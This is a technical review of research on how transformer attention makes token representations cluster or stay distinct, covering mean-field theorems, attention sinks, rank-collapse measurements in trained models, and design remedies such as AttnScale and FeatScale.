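*A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) starts from a layer that adds attention's output to each token and then scales the token back to length 1. If the layer adds only a small fraction h of the output, the part that points along the token changes only its length, which the rescaling undoes. The rest turns the token by an amount proportional to h. Dividing the token's change by h and letting h shrink to zero gives an equation for continuous motion.

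Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, mostly study the case in which the query, key and value matrices Q, K and V are all the identity:

dxᵢ/dt = yᵢ − (xᵢ·yᵢ)xᵢ,  where yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ and Aᵢⱼ = e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ e^(β xᵢ·xₖ)

Here xᵢ is token i, a vector of length 1, and yᵢ is the average that attention computes for it. The inverse temperature β multiplies all the scores. At β = 0, every token attends equally to all the others. As β grows, each token attends more to those closest to it. A token's score with itself is β, so β is also the logit bound α.

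The model leaves out feed-forward layers, multiple heads and the causal mask, and it uses the same weights at every depth. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, also shares its weights across layers. Its normalization gains are nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so scaling to length 1 is a reasonable approximation of ALBERT's normalization.

For vectors of length 1, attention is the Gaussian blur that Marin and colleagues described, with a width of about 1/√β. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, uses this to identify the model with a form of mean-shift clustering, an older algorithm that moves each data point towards the nearest dense region.

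### When all tokens meet at one point

The main theorems for V = I cover these cases:

| Features | β | Q and K | Starting tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 3 | Any β ≥ 0 | Identity | Almost all | One point |
| d = 2 | Any β ≥ −0.16 | Identity | Almost all | One point |
| d ≥ 2 | Any β > 0 | Any fixed matrices | All in one open hemisphere | One point, exponentially fast |

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero if the starting tokens are random. The proof of the first row uses an energy, the sum of e^(β xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs, which never falls as the tokens move. The tokens always approach a resting state, and every resting state except full agreement is a saddle, where some small push raises the energy further. *Synchronization on circles and spheres with nonlinear interactions* (Criscitiello, Rebjock and colleagues, 2024) gives one such proof. With three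 or more features, all the tokens can be pushed at once in a continuum of directions, and some direction brings them closer together.

Tokens on a circle can be pushed in fewer directions. Earlier proofs for the circle covered only β up to 1 or β above a multiple of n². *Synchronization of mean-field models on the circle* (2025) covered the values in between.

The hemisphere result follows from the same averaging argument. If some direction w has a positive dot product with every token, the token with the smallest dot product can only move towards w. The argument requires only positive weights, so Q and K can be arbitrary. Random tokens always share a hemisphere if there are no more tokens than features. With 512 features, the probability that random tokens share a hemisphere is exactly one half for 1,024 tokens and below one in a million for 1,200. Tokens in trained models may be more likely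 to share one. They do if every pair has a positive cosine similarity, because any token's direction can then serve as w.

These results give little information about how fast tokens converge. In the hemisphere case, the guaranteed rate is 1/(2n e^(2β)). With 32 tokens and β = 8, the guarantee allows more than 500 million units of time for one minus the cosine of the angle between a token and the meeting point to fall by a factor of e. Tokens that are already close together converge much faster. Rigollet shows that the post-norm rate of e^(−2t) then holds for any β, so the delay must occur before the tokens get close together.

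When V = −I, the energy falls, tokens repel one another, and the lowest-energy arrangements spread them over the sphere. Rigollet notes that when β is large, a continuous distribution of infinitely many tokens on a circle can converge to several points, although almost every finite set converges to a single point.

### Several limits when vectors can grow

Without normalization, tokens can stay apart even in the infinite-depth limit. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) study dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ AᵢⱼVxⱼ, in which the vectors usually grow without bound. They therefore track rescaled tokens zᵢ = e^(−tV)xᵢ, which removes the growth that V alone would cause.

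| Value matrix | Queries and keys | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| V = I | QᵀK positive definite | Each zᵢ tends to 0 or to a point on the boundary of a convex polytope |
| Largest eigenvalue in size is real, positive and simple, with eigenvector φ | (Qφ)·(Kφ) > 0 | Each zᵢ approaches one of at most three parallel hyperplanes |
| V multiplies one subspace by λ > 0 and has only eigenvalues smaller than λ in size on a complementary one | QᵀK positive definite | A polytope boundary, or 0, in the first subspace, with no restriction in the other |
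| V = −I | QᵀK = I | Every xᵢ tends to 0 |

In simulations of the first case, tokens went to the corners of the polytope, and there were usually far fewer corners than tokens. The starting tokens and QᵀK determine the polytope, but Geshkovski and colleagues know of no way to predict it without running the model.

A one-feature example shows how tokens can avoid agreement. Two tokens start at 1 and −1, with all weights equal to 1. Each token's score with itself is positive and its score with the other is negative, so it moves away from zero, which widens the difference between the scores. The rescaled values settle near 0.95 and −0.95. Dovonon and colleagues' rule that positive value eigenvalues make the shared component dominate does not apply here because it assumes fixed attention. In this example, the scores grow roughly like e^(2t), so the attention weights have no positive lower bound.

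The hyperplane result leaves less variety among tokens than it seems to, because the only coordinate it constrains, the one along φ, outgrows all the others in the original vectors. Tokens whose limit in that coordinate is not zero therefore line up with φ or −φ, which is rank collapse with two signs. The condition on V is also less common than Geshkovski and colleagues suggest by calling it "generic". In their experiments, about 14% of random 128 by 128 matrices had a leading eigenvalue of the required kind, as did some of ALBERT's trained value matrices.

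### Why separate groups last so long

On the sphere, groups last because the attention weights between them are exponentially small. Take two equally large groups, each with all its tokens at one point, at an angle θ to each other. A token's total weight on the other group is

w = 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ)))

The size of the groups cancels out. If a layer adds attention's full output and then normalizes, the new angle θ′ satisfies

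tan(θ′/2) = (1 − w) tan(θ/2)

so the groups approach each other only as fast as w allows. The table starts them at right angles.

| β | Initial weight on the other group | Cosine after 48 layers | Layers until the cosine exceeds 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.00 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.00 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.02 | about 390 |
| 16 | 0.00001% | 0.000005 | about 560,000 |

Within a tight group, the differences between tokens still halve in every layer, as usual under post-norm. Doubling β from 4 to 8 therefore does not change how fast tokens within a tight group become alike, but it makes separate groups take about 20 times as long to merge.

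Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove a general version. Each of the n tokens starts in one of k caps on the sphere, with a cosine of at least 1 − ε to the cap's centre, where ε is below 1/16. Let c be the largest cosine between points in different caps after the caps are widened to 2ε. The theorem requires

1 − c − 8ε − (1/β) log(2n²/ε) > 0

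with the left side staying above some positive constant as β grows. Every token then remains in its widened cap until at least time (ε/n)e^((1 − c)β), and for most of that period the tokens within a cap are exponentially close to one another.

The condition includes a logarithm because many tiny weights can add up. For 1,000 tokens in two caps whose centres are at right angles, with ε = 0.01, the condition requires β above 36. *Attention's forward pass and Frank-Wolfe* (2025) gives a similar estimate in a related model, where a token in a group of m has at most (n − m)m e^(−λβ) of its weight outside the group, and λ depends on how well separated the groups are.

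The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with five tokens on a circle and β = 4. This example cannot satisfy the condition, because 1 − c is at most 2 and the terms subtracted from it total at least 2.09. Even so, two groups formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356.

Groups merge one after another. At β = 8, when two groups have a cosine of 0.5, about 1.8% of each group's attention weight goes to the other, roughly 50 times as much as when they are at right angles. Bruno and colleagues prove that as β tends to infinity, only the closest pair moves in the time that pair takes to merge. The energy therefore stays flat for long periods and jumps at each merger.

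### How the groups form

The metastability theorem assumes that the groups already exist. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2024) shows how they can arise from tokens spread at random. A random sample of N tokens is slightly denser in some places than in others, by an amount of order 1/√N, and attention amplifies the unevenness. The density of tokens on a circle can be written as a sum of waves, and the paper shows that the fastest-growing wave has a number of peaks that increases like √β. This fits the width of the blur, 1/√β, since a circle has room for about √β intervals of that width. The pattern then persists for a time of order log N. The proof uses a variant of the model that divides by n instead of by the softmax total.

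In the 2023 simulations on the circle, tokens settled into two groups at β = 4 and three at β = 9. Each result comes from a single run, so it is only a rough check.

Bruno and colleagues (2025) study general weight matrices, let β grow slowly with the number of tokens, and find three successive phases.

1. In a time that does not depend on β, the tokens flatten onto a subspace determined by VKᵀQ.
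2. Over a time of order β, they gather into groups within that subspace or spread out, depending on the weights.
3. Over times that are exponential in β, the groups merge in pairs.

The flattening involves almost no averaging over different tokens. If tokens cover the whole sphere and attention is very sharp, each token x attends mostly to tokens almost exactly in the direction KᵀQx, where the attention score is highest. Attention then returns a vector proportional to VKᵀQx, regardless of where the other tokens are. The layer acts as a linear map followed by normalization, so the loss of rank in this phase comes from the weights.

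Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, calculate how long this description stays accurate. Let E be the space of eigenvectors for the largest eigenvalue of VKᵀQ. They project every starting token onto E, scale it back to length 1, and compare the resulting distribution with the actual one at time t. The distance between the two, roughly how far tokens would have to move to turn one into the other, is at most

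2√(log(β + 1)/β) · (e^(C₁t) − e^(C₀t)) + C₂e^(−ct)

where the constants do not depend on β or t. The second term shrinks as tokens approach E, while the first grows as the effects of finite β build up. The description therefore holds up to times of order log β. The theorem requires QᵀK to be invertible, VKᵀQ to be symmetric with a gap below its largest eigenvalue, and the starting distribution to have a positive, continuous density everywhere on the sphere without too much of it near the directions perpendicular to E.

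The limit depends on the input. If E is a line, each token goes to the end that matches the sign of its starting coordinate along that line. If Q, K and V are all the identity, E is the whole space and the projected distribution is the same as the starting one, so the tokens don't move in this phase.

Later, the value matrix V becomes the main influence on the direction along which tokens gather. Alcalde and colleagues simulated 200 tokens with three features and β = 100, using V = diag(−1, 1, −2) and QᵀK = diag(−1, −1, 1). The tokens first gathered along the first axis, as expected from VKᵀQ, and then along the second, the leading eigenvector of V. This switch from VKᵀQ to V is so far a conjecture supported by experiments like this one.

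Alcalde and colleagues consider the early phase the most relevant one for practical networks. The order of events supports this, but the bound is weak at realistic values of the sharpness β. The factor 2√(log(β + 1)/β) is 0.43 at β = 100 and falls to 0.01 only when β reaches about 530,000. The density assumption also fits practical networks poorly, since a few thousand tokens with thousands of features leave the sphere almost entirely empty. Alcalde and colleagues name finite numbers of tokens and layers as the natural next step.

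### What a few dozen layers can reach

How far a network gets through this process depends on how much time each layer covers. For two separate groups under post-norm, with attention's output added at full strength, each layer covers about half a unit of time, so 100 layers cover about 50 units. Under pre-norm, the token vectors get longer and turn more slowly, and if they start at length 1, 100 layers cover only about 4 units. At β = 4, the two groups in the table would then need more than 10,000 layers to merge, compared with 20 under post-norm. If each branch is scaled by 1/L, a network of L layers covers one unit of time however large L is, so adding layers brings it no closer to the infinite-time limit.

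A theorem about infinite time can therefore be correct but of little use for predicting the output of a network with a few dozen layers. Bruno and colleagues (2024) argue that the intermediate groups probably matter most in practice, because reaching a single cluster would take prohibitively many layers. While the tokens are in these intermediate groups, the output still depends on which tokens started near one another. Sharp attention first smooths out differences between similar tokens within each group, while keeping the differences between groups.

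The parts that the model leaves out can also change the later phases. For example, *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* reports stable clusters under a causal mask, which need not merge. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) adds noise and a trained feed-forward network to each layer. Tokens first cluster, then stay on a plateau through the middle layers. In the final layers, the feed-forward network can move them off the plateau in a direction that lowers the training loss.

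## What is measured in trained transformers

According to the theorems, a transformer's tokens can become alike or stay distinct depending on its learned weights and attention patterns, so researchers have measured trained models. The newest measurements address the dispute over whether value weights can offset the averaging.

### Changing how evenly a head attends

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues ran 50 sequences of web text through each of four trained language models: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. At each layer, they computed what every head would add to the input token matrix X under different attention patterns, with all weights held fixed. They scaled each head's contribution to match the size of the whole layer's attention output, because a single head changes X very little.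 The table gives the results for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over heads.

| What the head adds to each token | Average cosine similarity, compared with X |
|---|---|
| The token's own vector times H, with no mixing | Lower |
| The average that the trained head computes | Slightly higher |
| An even average over the token and all earlier ones | Much higher |

The value-output matrix H made tokens less alike, but the head's averaging more than offset this, so tokens ended up slightly more alike. The increase in similarity was larger in heads that attend more evenly. The researchers scored evenness from 0, where each token attends to only one token, to 1, where it attends equally to all the tokens it can see. Similarity rose noticeably in heads that scored above about 0.6.

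The same pattern appeared in the other models and on encyclopedia text and code, except that spreading attention evenly made less difference in GPT2-XL. GPT2-XL is also the only one of the four models whose normalization step changes the cosine similarity between tokens.

Súkeník and colleagues also derived conditions on H. Suppose X = βZ, where Z holds the normalized tokens, and let δ be the difference between two tokens in Z. As attention shifts from each token attending only to itself towards an even average, the average cosine

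- rises throughout if β · mean(δ · δH) > 0;
- falls throughout if β · mean(δ · δH) + mean(‖δH‖²) < 0.

The means are over pairs of tokens. The result is a single-layer approximation that assumes the updated tokens have positive dot products on average. If H is c times the identity matrix, the first condition becomes c > 0 and the second becomes −β < c < 0. With β = 1, these ranges match the eigenvalue rule of Dovonon and colleagues for networks of infinite depth, except at the endpoint −1.

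About half of the trained heads met the first condition, and few met the second. Value weights can therefore offset averaging, as Dovonon and colleagues argue, but in these models they seldom make evenly spread attention smooth less than uneven attention. The test evaluates each head separately, but a real layer adds the heads' outputs together, so one head can subtract another's average.

### Attention sinks

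Many heads in trained language models mix token representations very little because they send most of their attention to an attention sink, usually the first token, whatever it contains. This token is often a marker for the beginning of the text. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's vector is very long, but heads compute much shorter keys and values from it than from other tokens. A head that attends to the sink therefore adds almost nothing to the residual path.

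The attention matrix A alone is therefore a poor guide to smoothing. Suppose every token gives the first token a weight of 0.9. Any two rows of A then overlap by at least 0.9, so the contraction coefficient is at most 0.1, and applying A alone would remove at least 90% of the spread between tokens. But if the first token's value vector is zero, the head adds only the contribution from the other tokens, which share the remaining weight of 0.1, and the residual connection preserves the existing differences between tokens.

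Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks to avoid mixing tokens too much. They measured how common sinks are in three versions of LLaMA 3.1, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. The table counts heads in which the first token receives, on average, at least 80% of the attention. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 7%.

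| Model | Layers | Heads | Share of heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

Barbero and colleagues also write that almost 80% of the attention in the largest model goes to the first token. But the table counts heads, not attention, so it implies only that the first token receives at least 63% of all attention.

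The increase with model size fits their explanation, because deeper models have more opportunities to mix. An experiment with small models of about 120 million parameters also fits it. They trained these models on the same amount of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and longer contexts produced many more.

An attention sink can keep a head nearly inactive until a particular pattern occurs. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The apostrophe's value vector has the largest norm and the marker's has the smallest, so the head adds little to a token's representation unless that token follows an apostrophe.

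To test how the beginning marker affects mixing, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked the effect on the other tokens' vectors through Gemma 7B. The effect was much larger without the marker. The researchers also gave the model sums of increasing length and measured how far the final token vectors were from their mean. The vectors were more spread out with the marker, and the difference grew as the sums got longer.

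These two tests are weakened by the fact that a model that always saw the marker in training may malfunction without it. In one of the paper's small models, removing the marker cut the share of sink heads (here with a threshold of 30% of attention) from 91% to 0.05%, but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The extra mixing in Gemma 7B may partly result from such a malfunction. The distance from the mean also grows when token vectors get longer, so it does not measure similarity alone.

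In the small models, different ways of packing documents into training sequences also produced sinks in 28% to 91% of heads, while the loss stayed between 2.67 and 2.70. This casts doubt on the suggestion that capable models need strong sinks, though much larger models might still need them.

A head could also avoid mixing if each token attended only to itself. Súkeník and colleagues found that at least 40% of the attention went from tokens to themselves in 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. They suggest that sinks are more common because they need smaller weights. In a simplified case with 256 token vectors at right angles to each other, the singular values of the query-key matrix must add up to 16κ for a sink and 256κ for tokens attending to themselves, where κ sets how sharp attention is. Training usually penalizes large weights, so it favors the sink.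 This advantage can disappear if the tokens need the update that attending to themselves would provide, because with a sink the feed-forward layer has to supply it.

### One long token can look like rank collapse

The first token's long vector complicates measurements of rank. For example, 101 token vectors at right angles to one another, all of length 1, have an effective rank of 101. If the first grows to length 1,000, the effective rank falls to about 2, although no vector has changed direction. The average cosine stays at 0 and the difference-to-mean ratio stays at 10.

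Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show that this happens in real models. Earlier work had found that the entropy of the singular values drops sharply in the middle layers of language models. This entropy resembles the logarithm of the effective rank but uses squared singular values, which gives the largest one even more weight. Let M be the squared length of the first token, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and a the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest singular value σ₁ then satisfies

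σ₁² ≥ M + aR

and accounts for at least (M + aR)/(M + R) of the total. In the example, M is a million, R is 100 and a is 0, so this share is 99.99%.

In a test of six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems, including LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B, the entropy of the representations dropped and attention sinks appeared when the first token's vector grew a thousand to ten thousand times longer, usually within the first few layers. Layer-to-layer changes in that vector's length and in the entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In middle layers, the alignment term aR was small compared with M, so the low entropy came mainly from the length of the first token's vector, not from other tokens aligning with it.

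An intervention supports this explanation. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token. The token's vector no longer grew as long, the entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of sink heads fell from at least 85% to zero. The results were less clear in other models, because some develop the long vector in several stages, and in some cases the sinks remained after the entropy had recovered.

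The entropy also recovers on its own near the end of the network, where the other token vectors grow longer and the first is less than ten times their length. A single long vector easily explains this recovery, but averaging that had erased the differences between tokens would not. Low entropy also doesn't mean that the middle layers have lost useful information. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's token vectors worked best at 25–75% of the network's depth, although next-word predictions kept improving up to the last layer.

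The attention patterns suggest that broad mixing occurs in only a small fraction of the layers. It was confined to the first layer in some models and lasted for about the first 20% of layers in others. Attention sinks dominated after that, and in the last layers of many models, heads attended sharply to a token itself or to the one before it. An 80-layer model would therefore have at most about 16 layers of broad mixing, far fewer than the 80 assumed by a theorem that treats all the layers as similar.

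### Similarity across the layers of intact models

Direct comparisons of tokens give mixed results. *OrthoRank* (2025) measures cosine similarity between tokens across the layers of five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Tokens became more similar to the first token with depth, even when they were a thousand positions away. Their similarity to the token at position 50 showed no consistent trend. Tokens therefore seem to become more similar to the first token in particular, rather than to one another in general.

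Súkeník and colleagues found that in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, every token they tested had a negative cosine similarity with the beginning marker, which is the sink. This is compatible with the trend in the Llama models, since a cosine can rise and still be negative.

*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports a large group of tokens in GPT-2 Medium whose cosine similarity with one another is 1, while other tokens point in different directions. The paper calls this partial rank collapse. The group resembles the long-lived groups in the clustering theory, but this resemblance does not show that the theory's mechanism produced it.

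*ShiftRAG* (2026) gives the strongest recent evidence of growing similarity. In Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B, the covariance between the vectors of different tokens generally rose with depth, while the effective rank fell or stayed low. Both measures can be misleading, because covariance also rises when vectors get longer, and one long vector can keep the effective rank low. The trend was clearest in late layers, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy recovers in those layers. The two results are hard to reconcile without a common measure.

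In an earlier study, Wu and colleagues passed 3,000 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia through BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The token matrices kept full rank in all four models, and their smallest singular value stayed well above zero. But the average absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose, so the tokens crowded into a narrow range of directions. Full rank rules out exact collapse, but tokens can still be very similar.

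### Models with parts removed

The first tests of the collapse theorems used networks with some components removed. In 2021, Dong and colleagues measured the relative size of token differences at each layer of BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training. With only the attention layers left, the differences vanished rapidly. Residual connections prevented this.

The experiment confirms that averaging dominates when nothing counteracts it, but the weights were trained in a complete network. Dong and colleagues warn that removing residual connections drastically shifts the distribution of inputs to the feed-forward layers, so the result does not show how a trained transformer behaves. The same caution applies to Wang and colleagues' test of DeiT-S without residual connections.

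Wu and colleagues added the parts back to BERT in different combinations, using the same 3,000 excerpts. They also compared attention with no mask, a causal mask, a window of one token on either side, and a window of only the previous token. In all four cases, each token could also attend to itself.

| Parts of BERT | Size of the token differences with depth |
|---|---|
| Attention only | Falls exponentially towards zero, more slowly with local windows |
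| Attention and normalization, random weights | Settles well above zero |
| Attention and residual connections | Unstable, especially in deeper layers |
| Complete transformer | Relatively stable |

The first row supports the prediction that local windows slow the collapse. The second row shows that normalization can stop the differences between tokens from vanishing even without special value weights, and 128-layer networks with random weights behaved the same way. In trained models, normalization helped only together with the other parts.

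This study measured the absolute size of the differences among token vectors, so in the attention-only network they can shrink partly because the value weights shorten every vector, including the mean. Normalization prevents that shortening, so some of the contrast between the first two rows may reflect vector length rather than similarity.

Wu and colleagues also varied the temperature in attention-only networks with trained weights. A lower temperature slowed the early collapse under every mask, as they had predicted. The effect was largest without a local window and in shallow layers.

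### What each kind of layer does

Other studies kept the network intact and compared the tokens before and after each step. Park and Kim found that attention mostly weakens fine spatial detail in images. They also found that feed-forward layers strengthen it, except early in the network.

Dovonon and colleagues measured the difference-to-mean ratio itself. They tested a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR100, a set of tiny photographs; five larger ones trained on ImageNet; and Crammed BERT, a language model designed to be trained in a day on one graphics processor. The first three columns of numbers give the change in the ratio for each type of layer, and the last two give attention's effect on the other measures.

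| Model | Ratio: normalization | Ratio: attention | Ratio: feed-forward | Cosine: attention | Effective rank: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti (CIFAR100) | −0.073 | −0.165 | +0.425 | +0.040 | −0.2 |
| ViT-S | −0.126 | −0.123 | +0.175 | +0.129 | −15.5 |
| ViT-B | +0.157 | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.163 | −10.2 |
| DeiT-B | +0.338 | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.192 | −14.3 |
| ViT-L | −0.364 | +0.008 | +0.624 | +0.072 | −18.7 |
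| DeiT3-L | +0.811 | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.211 | −16.9 |
| Crammed BERT | −0.915 | +0.994 | +0.914 | +0.263 | −5.9 |

Attention lowered the ratio in five of the seven models, left it almost unchanged in ViT-L and raised it in Crammed BERT. Feed-forward layers raised it in six of the seven. These results broadly agree with Park and Kim's, although the measures differ.

By the other two measures, attention made tokens more alike in all seven models, including Crammed BERT. The disagreement is possible because a long token counts for more in the ratio than in the average cosine. Four tokens are enough to produce it:

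| Token vectors | Ratio | Average cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 10) | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Here one token joins a group while another token's vector gets longer, and all three measures change in the same directions as in Crammed BERT. This shows how the results can be consistent with each other, but we don't know whether long token vectors caused the pattern in that model.

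Normalization raised the effective rank in every model, by 0.6 to 19. Rescaling tokens cannot raise the exact rank, but making their lengths more equal can give more weight to directions that a few long tokens had outweighed. Feed-forward layers lowered the effective rank in six models, even though they usually raised the ratio.

From the first layer to the last, token representations in the ImageNet models became more similar by all three measures, though the effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In the CIFAR100 model they became less similar by all three measures, and in Crammed BERT their similarity fluctuated. These results contradict the claim that vision transformers inevitably lose token differences with depth.

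Dovonon and colleagues also trained new versions of three models to test their rule about eigenvalues. They kept the eigenvalues of H between −1 and 0 in "sharpening" models and between 0 and 1 in "smoothing" ones. On CIFAR100, attention raised the ratio by 0.418 in the sharpening model and lowered it by 0.121 in the smoothing model, as the rule predicts. With ViT-S on ImageNet, the opposite happened, and attention lowered the ratio by 0.048 in the sharpening model and raised it by 0.043 in the smoothing model. In Crammed BERT, attention lowered the ratio in both versions, and by more in the sharpening one. The sign of the eigenvalues therefore does not reliably determine how a complete transformer behaves, because it has feed-forward layers, several heads and normalization gains that can reverse the effect.

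### Why the results seem to conflict

The choice of measure explains some apparent contradictions, such as two studies that seem to find opposite effects of disabling the sink. Barbero and colleagues found that token vectors were less spread out without the beginning marker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first token's vector from growing and found that the entropy of the singular values rose, which suggests more variety. These findings can both be true, because stopping one token from dominating the singular values raises the entropy even if the other tokens mix more. The interventions also differ, since the first removes the token and the second only limits the length of its vector.

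The choice of measure matters less in some settings. *KiteNorm* (2026), which studies transformers that normalize after each residual addition, reports that several measures of rank collapse behave similarly. Its own measure averages over random initial weights. At that stage, training has not yet made any token's vector a thousand times longer than the rest, so the measures are less likely to differ.

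Training can also reverse the effect of a change to the network. In a small eight-layer transformer with random weights, Kalvakolanu found that keeping only an eighth of the attention weights' rank raised the effective rank of the final token vectors from 17.5 to 39.9. In trained GPT-2, the same approximation lowered the effective rank at layer 8 from 4.21 to 3.55 and raised the average cosine from 0.61 to 0.69. The approximation seems to discard mostly noise when the weights are random, but when they are trained, it seems to discard directions that heads use to select tokens.

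The figures for GPT-2 are uncertain. The unmodified model's effective rank at that layer was 4.21 in one run of the study and 3.16 in another, a larger difference than the approximation caused. Two other trained models changed in the same direction, so the reversal is more credible than its exact size.

Removing parts of a trained model can reverse the result, even when the remaining weights are unchanged. Wu and colleagues found that the differences between BERT's token representations vanished when they kept only attention, but the complete model's representations kept full rank on the same excerpts. The attention-only result therefore describes attention by itself, not the whole trained model.

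The difference in task may also explain why the ImageNet models became smoother with depth while Crammed BERT did not do so steadily. An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so its patches can become alike near the last layer, whereas a language model has to make a different prediction at each position. But these models also differ in training data and architecture, and the tokens of the CIFAR100 model, which is also an image classifier, became less alike.

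## Designs that restore token differences, and designs that use smoothing

Since 2022, researchers have proposed several changes to attention that keep token vectors further apart, and have usually reported higher accuracy. These gains do not prove that token similarity was limiting accuracy, because a change to attention tends to have several effects. In 2026, two researchers also raised accuracy with a design that makes tokens more alike.

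### Amplifying what plain averaging leaves out

Wang and colleagues followed their low-pass theorem with two remedies. The first, AttnScale, modifies each head's attention matrix in three steps.

1. Subtract the uniform average (1/n)**11**ᵀ, in which every weight is 1/n.
2. Multiply the remainder by 1 + ω, where ω is a number that training sets separately for each head in each layer.
3. Add the uniform average back.

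Â = (1/n)**11**ᵀ + (1 + ω)(A − (1/n)**11**ᵀ)

Training starts from ω = 0, which leaves A unchanged. A 12-layer model needs fewer than 100 extra parameters.

The rows of Â still sum to 1, because the rows of the remainder sum to 0. But if ω is positive, any weight below ω/((1 + ω)n) becomes negative, so the Perron-Frobenius argument no longer applies. The constant column keeps its eigenvalue of 1, and AttnScale multiplies every other eigenvalue by 1 + ω. The uniform average turns any column into a constant one, so adding or subtracting it doesn't change the differences between tokens in the output.

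For the two-token matrix with rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), ω = 2 gives the rows (1.4, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). The second eigenvalue rises from 0.4 to 1.2, so each application enlarges the gap between the tokens by 20% instead of shrinking it by 60%. For ω between 0 and 1.5, the second eigenvalue stays below 1, so the tokens still become equal, but more slowly than with the original matrix.

The second remedy, FeatScale, acts on the combined output of all the heads. It splits each feature into its shared component and its token differences, multiplies the first by 1 + s and the second by 1 + t, and adds the results. Each feature in each layer has its own s and t, which also start at 0. The table shows how the values 3 and 0 change under repeated application of the two-token matrix, with the difference-to-mean ratio listed after each set of values.

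| Applications | A alone | Ratio | AttnScale, ω = 2 | Ratio | FeatScale, s = 0, t = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.4, 1.2 | 0.33 | 4.2, 0.6 | 0.75 | 3.6, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.01, 1.98 | 0.008 | 11.9, 4.5 | 0.46 | 7.5, 0 | 1 |

Both methods widen the gap by 20% each time. AttnScale also amplifies the part of the difference that attention converts into the mean, so its ratio falls towards 1/3, while FeatScale's ratio stays at 1.

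In a complete layer, the effect of ω also depends on the value weights, so the same ω can protect token differences in one head and erase them in another. With a residual connection and H = 0.5, setting ω = 2 raises the factor for the differences from 1.2 to 1.6, above the shared component's 1.5, so the differences dominate. With H = −0.5, it lowers that factor from 0.8 to 0.4, below the shared component's 0.5, so the shared component dominates.

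### Gains that do not grow with depth

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet in 2022. The accuracy of the 12-layer image classifier DeiT-S rose from 79.8% to 80.7% with AttnScale and to 80.9% with FeatScale. The 24-layer version's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.1% and 81.3%, respectively. Two other image models, CaiT-S and Swin-S, gained 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

The remedies helped the deeper network less than the shallower one, although they should have helped it more if accumulated smoothing had been holding these models back. Doubling the depth added 0.7 points to the ordinary model but only 0.4 points to the models with either remedy. The comparison is imperfect because the two depths used different training recipes. The deeper model's baseline is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured 80.5% in their own run, but they also list a previously reported figure of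 81.0%, which would reduce the gains from the remedies at that depth to 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Their plots do show that FeatScale lowers similarity between tokens in deep layers, as intended. They also list 82.2% accuracy for a 24-layer DeiT-S that Gong and colleagues trained with penalties on similar patches. This result is better evidence that similarity harms deep image models, although the training added several losses, not just a penalty on cosine similarity.

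### Filters with several powers of the attention matrix

*Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* treats ordinary attention as the simplest of a family of graph filters. The paper's own filter adds the identity matrix and a high power of A:

w₀I + w₁A + w_K A^K

Training sets the three coefficients, and the user chooses K. Ordinary attention is the case where w₁ = 1 and the other two are 0. The paper proves that positive coefficients that sum to 1 give a low-pass filter, while coefficients with alternating signs can give a high-pass one.

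Computing A^K directly is expensive, so the method extends a straight line through the first two powers:

A^K ≈ A + (K − 1)(A² − A)

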